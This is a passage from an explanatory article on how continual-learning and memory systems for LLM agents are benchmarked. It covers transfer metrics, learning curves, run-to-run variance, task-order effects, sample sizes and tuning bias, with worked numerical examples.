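Exposure to long histories accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy. On SWE-Bench Pro, Seq-RL scored 17.6 points higher than training on isolated tasks, and adding only the long history gave 16.9 of those points. It also gave 4.2 of the 4.6 points gained on look-up tasks and 3.0 of the 4.2 gained on action tasks. The remaining differences, at most 1.2 points, are well within the uncertainty. Practising several tasks in a row mainly shortened the agent's output. Seq-RL used 21% to 41% fewer output tokens than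 the version with only the long history, but needed about a third more computing time in training.

Even after Seq-RL, the agent did slightly worse on all three sets of tasks in persistent sessions than from a fresh start. The training taught it to avoid most of the harm from a long history, but not to succeed more often because of its experience. There may be more to gain when later tasks depend on earlier ones. On MemoryArena's chains of dependent tasks, Seq-RL made more progress than the original model in all four domains, though the researchers didn't test whether exposure to long histories alone would have produced the same improvement.

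### Ordinary tasks or purpose-built ones

Asawa and colleagues reject streams made by chaining tasks from existing benchmarks because those tasks were written to be independent of each other. In an August 2026 talk about this work, Asawa gave the example of AIME, a mathematics contest where solving the first problem probably won't help someone much on the second.

Froger and colleagues make the opposite complaint about purpose-built streams. If designers choose tasks because memory will help with them, the results cannot show whether keeping a session open helps or hurts on tasks an agent could do well from a fresh start.

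Both objections are sound, because the two designs answer different questions. A purpose-built stream tests whether an agent can learn when there is something to learn. If its gain is zero and the stream offers enough to learn from, the agent has failed to learn. Running ordinary tasks without resets tests whether an agent's accumulated past makes its normal work better or worse. A gap of zero could still mean that helpful and harmful effects cancelled out. A negative gap is easier to interpret because it shows that the agent would have done better with a reset, which a company can act on.

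The AIME example is also a weaker objection to the coding sessions. Forty issues from one software project share the same files, conventions and test commands, and the drop in effort shows that agents used this shared structure. Continual Learning Bench's own coding stream also uses bugs from an existing benchmark, so the two designs differ here mainly in how strictly they select tasks. In the study by Froger and colleagues, however, shared structure did not raise the success rate on coding. Knowing where the files are saves time, but the issues that agents fail may be hard for reasons that familiarity with the project doesn't help with.

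Ordinary benchmark tasks also differ somewhat from real work, because their writers specified each one completely so that an agent with no history could understand it. Real users tend to say "do the same for the other account" or "use the format from last time", and an agent that starts fresh can't follow such instructions. Tests without these requests probably understate how much people gain from an agent that keeps its history. They suit a company deciding whether to clear its agents' sessions between self-contained jobs, but a developer choosing between two memory systems needs tasks on which better memory could improve the results.

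## Measuring retention, transfer and adaptation to change

Agents with the same gain can have different strengths. At the furniture retailer, three agents might each average 0.2 more per task than they would without experience from earlier tasks. One might master refunds within a few tasks but lose the skill once it moves on to deliveries. Another might learn slowly but keep what it learns. A third might do well until the retailer changes its refund rule, then keep applying the old one. To tell them apart, a tester needs scores on work the agent did earlier, work it has not reached yet, and work whose rules have changed.

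### A table of scores over time

Researchers who train neural networks on one task after another first ran into this problem because a network that learns a new task often gets worse at older ones. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed testing the network on every task after each stage of training and recording the results in a table, where R(i, j) is the score on task group j after stage i.

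Suppose the retailer's agent does a block of refunds, then a block of deliveries, then a block of stock orders, and the tester measures all three skills before the first block and after each one.

| | Refunds | Deliveries | Stock orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any experience | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After the refunds | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| After the deliveries | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| After the stock orders | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

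Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, here 0.6. Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier group with the score just after the agent learned it. With T groups,

backward transfer = average of R(T, j) − R(j, j), for j = 1 to T − 1

Refunds fell from 0.6 to 0.4 and deliveries from 0.7 to 0.6, so backward transfer is (−0.2 − 0.1) / 2 = −0.15. A negative value means the agent forgot, and a positive one means later work improved its earlier skills.

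Forward transfer compares the score on each group just before the agent starts it with b(j), the score on that group before any experience:

forward transfer = average of R(j − 1, j) − b(j), for j = 2 to T

Experience with refunds did not improve the agent's score on deliveries, which stayed at 0.2. Its score on stock orders had already risen by 0.2, to 0.4, before it started on them, so forward transfer is (0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.10. An ordinary stateful run would never return to refunds, so its gain would not reflect the one-third drop in the refund score.

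*Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) defines "forward transfer" differently, comparing the score just after learning a group with the score of a separate model trained on that group alone. If separate models also reached 0.7 on deliveries and 0.8 on stock orders, forward transfer would be zero here, because the head start on stock orders did not raise the agent's score after learning them. This definition is close to gain, since it measures whether past experience improved the agent's eventual performance.

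Low forgetting can also reflect weak learning, because an agent that learned little has little to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks to recognise handwritten digits at twenty different rotations. Separate small networks, one for each rotation, forgot nothing but averaged only 56% accuracy after one pass through the data. Their method, which checks each update against stored examples from earlier tasks, averaged 86% with a backward transfer of +0.05.

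### Retesting an agent that learns from the test

Testing did no harm in those experiments because the network's weights stayed fixed during a test and the test images were different from the training images. An agent in a persistent environment has neither protection. If a tester gives it an old refund task again, its conversation grows, it may write new notes, and the refund tool changes the database. The test therefore adds to the agent's experience and can affect its later work. The customer may also have received the refund already, in which case a competent agent should refuse to issue it again.

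Reusing the same task creates another problem, because the agent may repeat an answer it remembers. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026), which studies models that store what they learn as text, avoids this by using a separate set of test tasks for each stage. The learner never updates its stored text from these tasks.

To keep the agent from learning from a test, a tester can pause the stream, copy the whole state and test on the copy. The copy has to include the conversation, the agent's files, any memory store it searches, the company's databases and the simulated clock. Each test task needs a fresh copy so that earlier tests don't affect later ones. The tester then deletes the copies and lets the original agent continue. Froger and colleagues used the same technique in training. Copying works less well if the agent uses a live website or another service that the tester cannot copy.

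The main cost is the extra model use. *SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) proposes that after each new issue, a coding agent be retested on every issue it has seen so far. For a project with 50 issues, that means 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain history cost about $0.36 per issue in Asawa and colleagues' coding stream. At that price, 50 issues would cost $18 and the full set of tests about $460, before any repeats. A tester who wants only the summary figures, average accuracy and backward transfer, needs just 99 tests, because these figures use only the score on each issue right after the agent learns it and the score at the end.

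Copying the state does not help when the world has changed. Suppose the retailer raises the limit for refunds without a return number from $100 to $150. An agent that still asks for a number on a $120 refund remembers a rule that no longer applies. Grading against the new rule would make this agent seem to have forgotten, but grading against the old rule would do the same to an agent that had adapted. It is better to report scores separately for tasks affected by the change and tasks that are not. A lower score on $300 refunds, where the rule is the same as before, suggests forgetting, while failures on $120 refunds suggest an outdated belief.

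### Losing old skills without forgetting anything

An agent's scores on old tasks can also fall when it has no memory. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EvoHarnessBench* by keeping the tasks fixed and expanding the harness. They rearranged tasks from EnterpriseOps-Gym and from Agents' Last Exam, a collection of professional computer work, into 17 streams of three to six stages. Each stage adds tools, skills (written procedures that the agent can look up) or specialist agents that a lead agent can delegate to. Each task first appears when everything it needs is available. By the last stage, an average of 89% of the available tools are irrelevant to a given task.

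In the main test, a fresh agent starts at every stage and carries nothing over. It still did worse on some earlier tasks, although everything it needed was still available. The largest losses were 5.3% with more tools, 4.0% with more skills and 34.7% with more specialist agents. The last figure appears to be a relative change. It comes from Codex running GPT-5 on the tasks from Agents' Last Exam, where it passed only 4% to 5% of 63 tasks, so the loss would be one or two tasks.

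Failures on the EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks give better evidence that the effect is real. On tasks the lead agent could no longer do after the pool of specialists grew, it had more often stopped calling specialists it had used successfully before than been distracted by irrelevant new ones. More options did not always lower performance. With the full tool catalogue, GPT-5 passed 30.2% of the EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks, compared with 26.0% when given only the tools each task required, though it used almost three times as many tokens.

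A fresh agent is a useful control when measuring memory. If an experienced agent loses 10 points on old tasks after the company adds new software, and a fresh agent also loses 10, the new software probably caused the drop, rather than forgetting.

Ke and colleagues also let agents learn between stages, and found that methods that improved results on old tasks sometimes made them worse on new ones. They use forward transfer in yet another sense, to mean the change in the score on a stage's new tasks from just before the agent learns at that stage to just after. In the retailer example it would be 0.45 instead of 0.10, because it mostly captures learning from the current block. GEPA, which rewrites an agent's instructions using feedback, and Meta-Harness, which rewrites the harness's code, both improved results on earlier tasks as the tool catalogue grew. But on the new tasks from Agents' Last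 Exam, forward transfer was −28.5% for GEPA and −11.1% for Meta-Harness. Those tasks had pass rates of about 11%, so these figures also depend on very few successes.

### Splitting gain where the environment changes

Continual Learning Bench gets some of this information without retesting anything. Its streams consist of stretches in which conditions stay the same, such as the questions before the database migration and those after it. Asawa and colleagues split normalized gain at the boundaries. Stability is the part that comes from the first task of each stretch, when the agent has only its older experience to draw on. Plasticity is the part that comes from the remaining tasks, when it has had some feedback under the new conditions:

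stability = (sum of gains on first tasks / number of tasks in the stream) / (maximum reward − mean stateless reward)

plasticity = (sum of gains on other tasks / number of tasks in the stream) / (maximum reward − mean stateless reward)

Stability and plasticity add up to the normalized gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability of the twelve agents but adapted less well within each stretch. Claude Code and the agents with plain history had the highest plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain history had almost no stability. Asawa and colleagues take this to mean that these two agents gained mainly from repeated exposure to the same conditions and lost information when conditions changed.

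That reading is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Based on the published schedules, only about 20 of the 301 tasks start a new stretch, and six of those are the first task in their stream, when the agent has no earlier experience to draw on. In the database stream, the evidence comes entirely from question 21.

The formula also makes stability look small. For example, an agent might face a stream of 40 tasks with one change halfway, a maximum reward of 1 and a stateless score of 0.4 on every task. It gains nothing on task 1, loses 0.3 on task 21 because it trusts outdated notes, and gains 0.3 on each of the other 38. Its plasticity is 47.5% and its stability is −1.25%. A reader could easily dismiss −1.25% as noise, although the loss on task 21 was as large as each of the 38 gains. Dividing by the number of first tasks instead of the length of the stream, and leaving out task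 1, gives −50%, which describes the failure better.

Continual Learning Bench also departs from the older meanings of these terms, which can be confusing. In *From a Prompt to Repertoires* and most earlier research, plasticity is the improvement on the current task and stability is the average change on earlier ones. Continual Learning Bench's stability measures how well old experience carries over to new conditions, so it is closer to forward transfer. Most readers would say the agent in Cohort Studies that reused the same survival estimates failed at retention, because it ignored evidence from earlier studies. Asawa and colleagues classify this as a failure of plasticity, and it did occur partway through a stretch.

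Not every boundary tests whether an agent can drop a stale belief. In the radio stream, the full set of channels never changes, and each new stage only makes more of them visible. The survival patterns in Cohort Studies and the growth rates in Sales Prediction also stay fixed. An agent that kept its correct early conclusions would do well in all three. In the database stream, however, some facts do become outdated. In the poker stream, two of the opponents come back after an absence. A tester could check whether the agent remembered what it had learned about each opponent by comparing the first few hands after each return with the first few hands of the original meeting.

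### Combining everything into one score

Joshi and colleagues would rather have a single number. They arranged 273 issues from eight Python projects into sequences, with easier issues generally first, and defined a combined score:

CL-Score = average accuracy − λ₁ × forgetting + λ₂ × forward transfer + λ₃ × backward transfer + λ₄ × learning speed + balance

The tester chooses each weight λ. Balance is the harmonic mean of plasticity and stability. Plasticity here means the average score on each task right after the agent learns it, and stability is 1 minus forgetting.

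Forgetting therefore counts three times, because it has its own term, lowers the balance, and appears again as negative backward transfer. In the retailer example, forgetting is 0.15 and backward transfer is −0.15, so the two terms give the same information.

The ranking can depend entirely on the weights. The retailer's agent has a balance of 0.77, while a steadier agent that learns each skill to 0.5, never forgets and has no forward transfer has a balance of 0.67. In this comparison, the weight on learning speed is zero and the weight on forward transfer is 1 unless all the weights are zero.

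| Weight on forgetting and on backward transfer | Retailer's agent | Steadier agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all weights zero) | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.17 |

The retailer's agent wins, ties or loses depending on the weights, although its final average accuracy is higher (0.6 against 0.5). Joshi and colleagues deliberately leave the weights open and suggest, for example, penalizing forgetting more heavily for safety-critical code. A company that knows its priorities can sensibly choose its own weights, but scores with different weights are not comparable. Publishing the separate figures lets readers apply their own weights.

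The score has had little practical testing. The 2025 study describes the planned experiments but does not report full results. An early attempt with a standard test harness produced pass rates mostly below 8.5%, which the researchers considered unreliable.

### What a learning curve shows

A table with one row per stage is too coarse to show how fast an agent learned. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more often, which adds rows, and plotting a single column as a learning curve.

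*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, contains the largest set of such curves for agents. It has 134 tasks in areas such as science, software and formal mathematics. Agents can work on each task for at least 12 hours and submit work for scoring as they go. The harness also scores a copy of the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the result, so measuring progress doesn't influence it. This takes much less compute than copying the whole agent, because no model has to attempt anything new.

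The researchers ran five models three times on each task and averaged the best score so far over all tasks. A log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of time, fitted the averages closely:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score rises. With a ceiling of 60, a t_mid of one hour and a β of 0.5, the score is 30 after one hour, 40 after four and 48 after sixteen. The average R² was 0.998, meaning the curve accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the averaged scores over time.

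The fit is close enough to predict the average. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours forecast the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point on a 100-point scale. This would help someone decide how long to run agents on a large mix of tasks.

The average curve reveals very little about a single run. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, scoring 0 on each until a sudden breakthrough and 100 afterwards. If 20 breakthroughs have come by the first hour, 50 by the fourth and 70 by the twelfth, the average rises smoothly through 20, 50 and 70, although no run scored anything between 0 and 100. Individual runs in *EdgeBench* do have long plateaus and sudden jumps. In one, GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the score by at least 0.1 points. The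 biggest jump came in the fifth hour, which can't be seen from the average curve.

The method also helps to produce a smooth rise, because the best score so far can never fall and averaging over many tasks evens out the jumps. The exact formula is less certain than the R² suggests, since three other S-shaped curves fitted nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39. A straight line against the logarithm of time fitted clearly worse, with a typical error of 0.72.

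A rising best score is also weak evidence of learning, because repeated guessing will eventually raise it too. To check for this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1, so lucky guessing can't be the full explanation. But the continuous run also kept its unfinished work, and some of these tasks require thousands of lines of code. Part of the 6.9-point advantage may therefore come from having more time to build one thing rather than from learning how to build it.

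The researchers also compared how quickly models released between September 2025 and mid-2026 improved in their first two hours, using 18 tasks on which their first attempts scored about the same. Across release dates, the improvement doubled roughly every three months. Matching the first attempts helps reduce the influence of prior knowledge, though a newer model may still know more about how to refine a solution.

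All of this is learning within one long task. The agent starts each of the 134 tasks afresh, so the curves cannot show whether the first task made the second easier, and results may not carry over between a single long task and a series of tasks. In *EdgeBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. But when Froger and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the larger window for a long series of coding tasks, its success rate fell. The models and tasks differ, but one plausible reason is that most of the history in a single long task remains relevant, while much of the history from other tasks is irrelevant to the current one.

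*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the same idea across tasks. An agent does a series of machine-learning research tasks, writing and running code within a fixed budget for each. The researchers measure how earlier experience changes the agent's first solution to a new task, its exploration and its final result. These need separate measurements because an agent that reuses an old solution may start with a better score but finish with the same one it would have reached anyway, or a worse one if the old solution keeps it from trying anything else.

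## Repeating runs and varying the task order

Two runs of the same agent through the same tasks can give different scores, because a language model's output is partly random. A lucky answer affects only one result in an ordinary benchmark, but in a task stream it can also change what the agent remembers and therefore how it handles later tasks.

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) gives a clear example of how runs can differ. An agent had to check whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to a university in the city within an hour. The map website failed to show a route, so the agent calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, which gives distances on a sphere, and multiplied it by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road. Its answer was correct, and it saved the method. Whether and when the agent saved this formula to memory varied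 from run to run. The earlier it did, the more often it used the formula on later map tasks instead of the website's route finder.

Longer streams don't average out this kind of luck. Suppose an agent without memory has a 50% chance on each task. The standard deviation of its score across runs is about 8 percentage points over 40 tasks and 2.5 over 400. Now suppose the first task leaves the agent with either a good habit, which raises its chance to 60% for the rest of the stream, or a bad one, which lowers it to 40%. If both are equally likely, the average score is still about 50%, but the standard deviation rises to about 13 points over 40 tasks and 10 over 400. A tester can see this variation only by repeating the whole run.

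### Two memory systems tested again

Ye and colleagues retested two memory systems that had done well in earlier studies. Agent Workflow Memory summarizes successful attempts as step-by-step workflows and gives the agent every workflow. ReasoningBank saves more general lessons from successes and failures and retrieves the most relevant ones for each task.

The agents operated websites in three benchmarks: WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also involve images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). GPT-5-mini did the tasks and wrote the memories. It received the true result of each task before writing memories, whereas earlier studies relied on another model's judgment. The table gives the average success rate over three runs.

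| | WebArena | VisualWebArena | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8% | 54.9% | 29.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% (−0.7) | 54.5% (−0.4) | 28.0% (−1.7) |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% (+1.5) | 55.6% (+0.7) | 31.1% (+1.4) |

ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points on WebArena had a p-value of 0.23, meaning that if memory made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 23% of the time. Three more runs of each kind lowered the p-value to 0.07, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some types of task showed larger changes than the average, in both directions. Over six runs, ReasoningBank raised success on the shopping tasks from 45.8% to 51.1% but lowered it from 34.0% to 28.1% on the 48 tasks that involve several websites.

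The original studies reported larger gains from lower starting points. Agent Workflow Memory raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.7% to 36.3% on WebArena, and ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 of the tasks. On the same task sets, GPT-5-mini scored about 55% without memory. Ye and colleagues conclude that these systems add little when an agent is already strong.

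Their own test of Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. ReasoningBank raised the model's score from 49.0% to 51.0%, a much smaller gain than the original 7.2 points, from a similar starting score. The two tests used different harnesses, task sets and feedback. Studies of web agents have also usually reported a single run, so some of the original gain may have been luck.

### Does memory make results more variable?

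The three benchmarks divide into 12 groups of tasks, such as shopping or maps, so the two memory systems give 24 comparisons with an agent without memory. The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory in 17 comparisons, lower in five and unchanged in two. On WebArena's map tasks, the gap between the best and worst run grew from 2.8 points without memory to 8.3 with ReasoningBank.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a standard deviation calculated from three runs is very imprecise. Even if memory had no effect on variation, the standard deviation would increase by more than 50% in about 31% of such comparisons. That would be about 7 of the 24, and Ye and colleagues found 11.

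The two systems also share a baseline in each group, so one unusually steady set of baseline runs counts twice. This seems to have happened with SCUBA's 158 administration tasks, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points without memory and 2.1 and 1.6 with the two systems. The baseline's results show that 0.3 was low by chance. A task with success probability p gives mixed results over three runs with probability 3p(1 − p). Since 25.3% of these tasks had mixed results, p(1 − p) averages about 0.084. The standard deviation between independent runs should therefore be about √(0.084 / 158), or 2.3 points, and the runs with memory varied no more than that.

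Results with other models were less consistent. Across the default order and one shuffled order, ReasoningBank increased the variation in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about what chance would produce. The case against relying on single runs holds whether or not ReasoningBank increases variation, since the best and worst runs with these models also differed by 9 to 13 points in some groups of tasks.

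### An order that helped

Testers usually run WebArena's tasks in numerical order. Ye and colleagues noticed that this order starts with easier tasks, perhaps because the people who wrote them began with simple ones. In two of the three sequences they plotted, the agent without memory succeeded about 75% of the time at the start and less than 40% after task 150. The default order therefore acts as a hidden curriculum, which lets the agent learn from tasks it can do before it meets the hard ones, even though real users don't sort their requests from easy to hard.

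To see how much this mattered, the researchers shuffled the tasks in two different ways and ran each order three times.

| | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, no memory | 54.8% | – | – |
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, no memory | 54.9% | – | – |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
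| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

Shuffling the tasks on WebArena turned ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points over no memory into an average loss of 4.5. The evidence for this drop of about 6 points is much stronger than the evidence for the original gain, because the drop is several times its standard error. GPT-OSS-120B also did worse with ReasoningBank in a shuffled order than with no memory (37.0% against 40.6%), as did Gemini 2.5 Pro by a smaller margin. But on VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank did slightly better after shuffling, so the loss of 4.5 points is a result for one memory system on one benchmark.

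It is also unclear whether the curriculum caused the improvement. Tasks with neighbouring numbers may be similar, and the default order would then let an agent apply a lesson soon after learning it. A tester could separate the two explanations by keeping the tasks in order of difficulty but spreading similar ones apart.

### Wrong lessons from missing information

When Ye and colleagues read the memories ReasoningBank had saved, they found many sensible lessons that could not work in this environment. The model that wrote the memories had no information that the agent could only use a browser, so the memories often recommended calling a website's API, an interface for programs. They also advised asking the user for confirmation, but no user was there to reply, so an agent could wait until its time ran out.

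Unclear tasks led to other irrelevant lessons. One request on the shopping site mentioned teeth grinding and asked to see something that might help. The task required a page showing a mouth guard. The agent gave general health advice instead, failed, and saved a lesson about asking for a patient's medical history. In another case, the agent correctly answered that a customer had spent $0.00, but the grader accepted only "0". The agent concluded that it should have looked for purchases under other accounts.

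The researchers then gave the model that writes the memories the grading details and any error messages from the website, and told it to avoid advice about APIs and user confirmation. ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. They calculate that this recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling, but the agent still did worse than it did with no memory.

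Missing information therefore seems to be part of the problem, but it doesn't explain why the order matters. The model lacked the same information in the default order, where ReasoningBank did no harm overall. Hard tasks near the start of a shuffled stream may produce failures, and misleading lessons from those failures may then affect more of the later tasks. That can't fully explain the losses, since Agent Workflow Memory learns only from successes and lost about as much.

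### Order effects in other studies

Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects in *Speculate with Memory*, which shares several researchers with the first study. They tested whether a small model could predict an agent's next step so that software could prepare for it. Memory improved the predictions on all six benchmarks, whether the tasks came in their default order, shuffled or grouped by type. On ALFWorld's household chores, accuracy with the full memory system ranged from 38.0% to 42.4% depending on the order, compared with about 16% without memory. On WebArena, it stayed between 23.5% and 23.8%.

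These results are consistent with the losses on WebArena, because the small model was predicting steps in recordings of another agent's work. Its mistakes couldn't affect later steps or tasks, and the memory stored the other agent's actual steps. The study shows that task order can matter little when mistakes can't carry over to later tasks.

*Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of task order from other chance variation. It tests MemCon, a system that learns when to retrieve, combine or delete memories. Over five runs on ALFWorld, task order contributed a standard deviation of 1.8 points and the model's random choices contributed 1.1, for a combined standard deviation of √(1.8² + 1.1²), or 2.1 points. Repeating a single task order many times would measure only the 1.1 points from the model's random choices.

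MemCon scored 67.9% in that test, 8.2 points more than the memory system it was built on (p = 0.004). There is some reason for caution about these figures, because the average scores over five runs match the single-run scores in the study's main results to the decimal, for all four memory systems on all three benchmarks. Such a match would be very unlikely by chance.

*AgentStream* shows how much scores can vary in short streams. It tested five memory methods with three models, using 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks and three shuffled orders. In one case, GPT-5.4 averaged 50% on customer-service tasks with a spread of ±36 points. The average gain from memory was only 0.8 to 1.4 points, depending on how the researchers combined the benchmarks. The scores without memory appear to come from a single run per model. If those tasks vary as much as WebArena's, a run of 300 tasks has a standard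 deviation of about 1.6 points. One lucky run without memory could therefore lower the measured gain in all 15 comparisons for that model.

Task order can also change which agent looks best. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents the same 50 tasks from LifelongAgentBench in two orders. The agent that came first in one order came last in the other. The paper reports only the rankings for this test, so the scores may have been close.

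They then built histories in which the earlier tasks should either help or interfere with a chosen test task. To predict which tasks would help and which would interfere, they showed three models one task as a worked example and checked whether it raised or lowered their scores on another. In each sequence, the agent did five of these tasks, repeated the test task, did five more, and repeated the test task again. There were 30 sequences, each run five times. All eight agents improved after five helpful tasks. When interfering tasks followed, five of the eight lost some of that improvement. When helpful tasks followed interfering ones, seven recovered. An agent's score therefore depended heavily on what it had done most recently.

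Their measure of forgetting averages the drops below an earlier score and counts any rise as zero, so chance alone produces some apparent forgetting. If the score is a single pass or fail, an agent with a constant 50% chance of passing the test task would appear to forget 25 points on average. Subtracting the similar measure for improvements removes this bias. The agent with the most forgetting lost 18.1 points before this subtraction and 14.9 after it.

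Few benchmarks vary the order deliberately. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) does, along with the spacing between related tasks and the amount of interfering material between them.

### How many runs are enough

A tester comparing an agent with and without memory can estimate how many runs each version needs:

runs per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation between runs / gain)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size if it is real. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a gain of 1.5 takes 2 × 7.84 × (2 / 1.5)², or about 28 runs per version. With a standard deviation of 1 point, it takes about 7. The formula assumes a known standard deviation, and estimating it adds one or two runs.

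The p-value that Ye and colleagues report for their first three runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points on WebArena as a whole. With that much variation, reliably detecting a 1.5-point gain takes about 12 runs per version. Recent studies typically use three or five. The table gives the smallest gain that a given number of runs has an 80% chance of detecting, allowing for the extra uncertainty in small samples.

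| Runs per version | Standard deviation of 1 point | Standard deviation of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 points | 6.2 points |
| 5 | 2.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 30 | 0.7 points | 1.5 points |

Three or five runs are therefore enough to detect a large effect, such as the 8-point gain reported for MemCon, but not the one- or two-point gains that are common with stronger agents. A non-significant result from three runs is poor evidence that memory doesn't help.

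A cheap model makes more runs affordable. One pass through WebArena with GPT-5-mini costs about $25, so comparing two versions costs about $150 with three runs of each, $600 with 12 and $1,400 with 28. A pass through Continual Learning Bench with a more expensive agent cost up to $63, and a study may compare ten or more agents. Tasks within a run have to be done one after another, but testers can save time by doing several runs at once.

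Comparing two memory systems on the same set of shuffled orders can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose both systems vary as much as MemCon did on ALFWorld, with 1.8 points from the order and 1.1 from the model's random choices. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points takes about 31 runs per system if each system gets a different set of orders. If both get the same orders, and each order changes their scores by the same amount, the variation from the order cancels and about 9 pairs of runs are enough. The reduction will be smaller in practice because the same order doesn't affect all systems equally, as the changed rankings in PATH-Bench suggest.

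### Why tasks in one stream don't count separately

Suppose an agent goes through a stream of 40 tasks five times. In two runs, it saves a bad lesson early. Its scores are 60%, 62.5%, 60%, 35% and 37.5%, averaging 51%. The results within each run share a history, so the tester has only five independent observations. The standard error calculated from the five run scores is 6 points, and the 95% interval is 34% to 68%. Treating all 200 task results as independent would understate the standard error as 3.5 points and give an interval of 44% to 58%.

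Another way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which resamples the data. The tester draws five runs at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and averages their scores. After doing this thousands of times, the tester takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. The tester should draw whole runs, because drawing individual tasks would ignore the links between tasks in the same run and make the interval too narrow.

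Even when done correctly, the bootstrap gives too narrow an interval with very few runs. In this example, it gives roughly 40% to 61%. With three runs, there are only ten different combinations to draw, and the interval can never extend beyond the scores of the best and worst runs. The ordinary calculation from run scores is safer because it corrects for small samples.

Repeating one task sequence also measures only how much results vary by chance on that sequence, not whether they would hold for other tasks. To test that, a tester needs several different sequences and should resample those, as Froger and colleagues did, keeping all the runs of each sequence together.

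Li and colleagues, by contrast, based their significance tests on individual steps. Each of their benchmarks has many steps per task, and memory links the tasks, so their p-values below 0.001 overstate the certainty. This hardly matters for a 24-point improvement on ALFWorld, but the same method could make a small difference due to chance look significant.

### Tuning a system on the stream that scores it

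Memory systems have many settings, such as how many items to retrieve, when to delete old notes, and how to word the instructions for saving a lesson. Suppose a designer tries ten versions on a stream, one run each, and reports the best score. If all ten are equally good and the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the best score would still be about 3 points above the average by chance. The designer can remove this bias by running the chosen version again and reporting only the new runs.

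New runs don't solve a second problem, which is that the chosen settings may suit this particular stream. Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticize the same practice in reinforcement learning, which they call lifetime tuning. Researchers test each setting over an agent's whole lifetime, pick the best, and report its performance over a lifetime of the same length in the same environment. Nobody can run a deployed agent through its whole lifetime beforehand to choose its settings. In their experiments, all the algorithms did about equally well with lifetime tuning, but algorithms designed for continual learning beat the standard ones when the researchers could tune on only a fraction of the lifetime.

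An earlier version, *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024), shows how this happens. The researchers tuned each agent on the first k percent of its lifetime, fixed the settings, and then ran it for the full lifetime, usually ten times. In one game, an agent catches falling objects for 10 million steps while parts of what it sees swap places every 10,000 steps. A standard algorithm tuned on the first 1% performed well during that period, but its performance then collapsed. Tuning on that 1% had selected a learning rate ten times higher than tuning on the full lifetime did, which suggests that the settings that learn fastest at first are not the ones that keep working.

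Those agents learned by changing the weights of small neural networks, so the numbers don't apply to language models with memory. But the temptation is at least as strong with language models, because a designer can write almost anything into an agent's instructions. In Continual Learning Bench's database stream, the layout changes after question 20. A designer who had watched the whole stream could tell the agent to recheck its notes from time to time. The score would rise partly because the designer had learned about the change.

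The fix that Ye and colleagues tested raises a mild version of this concern. They read memories from the benchmark tasks, wrote instructions to prevent the mistakes they found, and measured the improvement on the same tasks. Telling a model that it can only use a browser is fair, since anyone deploying the agent would know that. But the improvement might be smaller on a new benchmark, where nobody had yet looked at the agent's mistakes.

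Jiang and colleagues chose MemCon's main settings for each model using 30 set-aside ALFWorld tasks, then used those settings on all six benchmarks. This guards against fitting the settings to the test tasks, but 30 tasks are too few to identify the best settings, because a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about 9 points with that many tasks.

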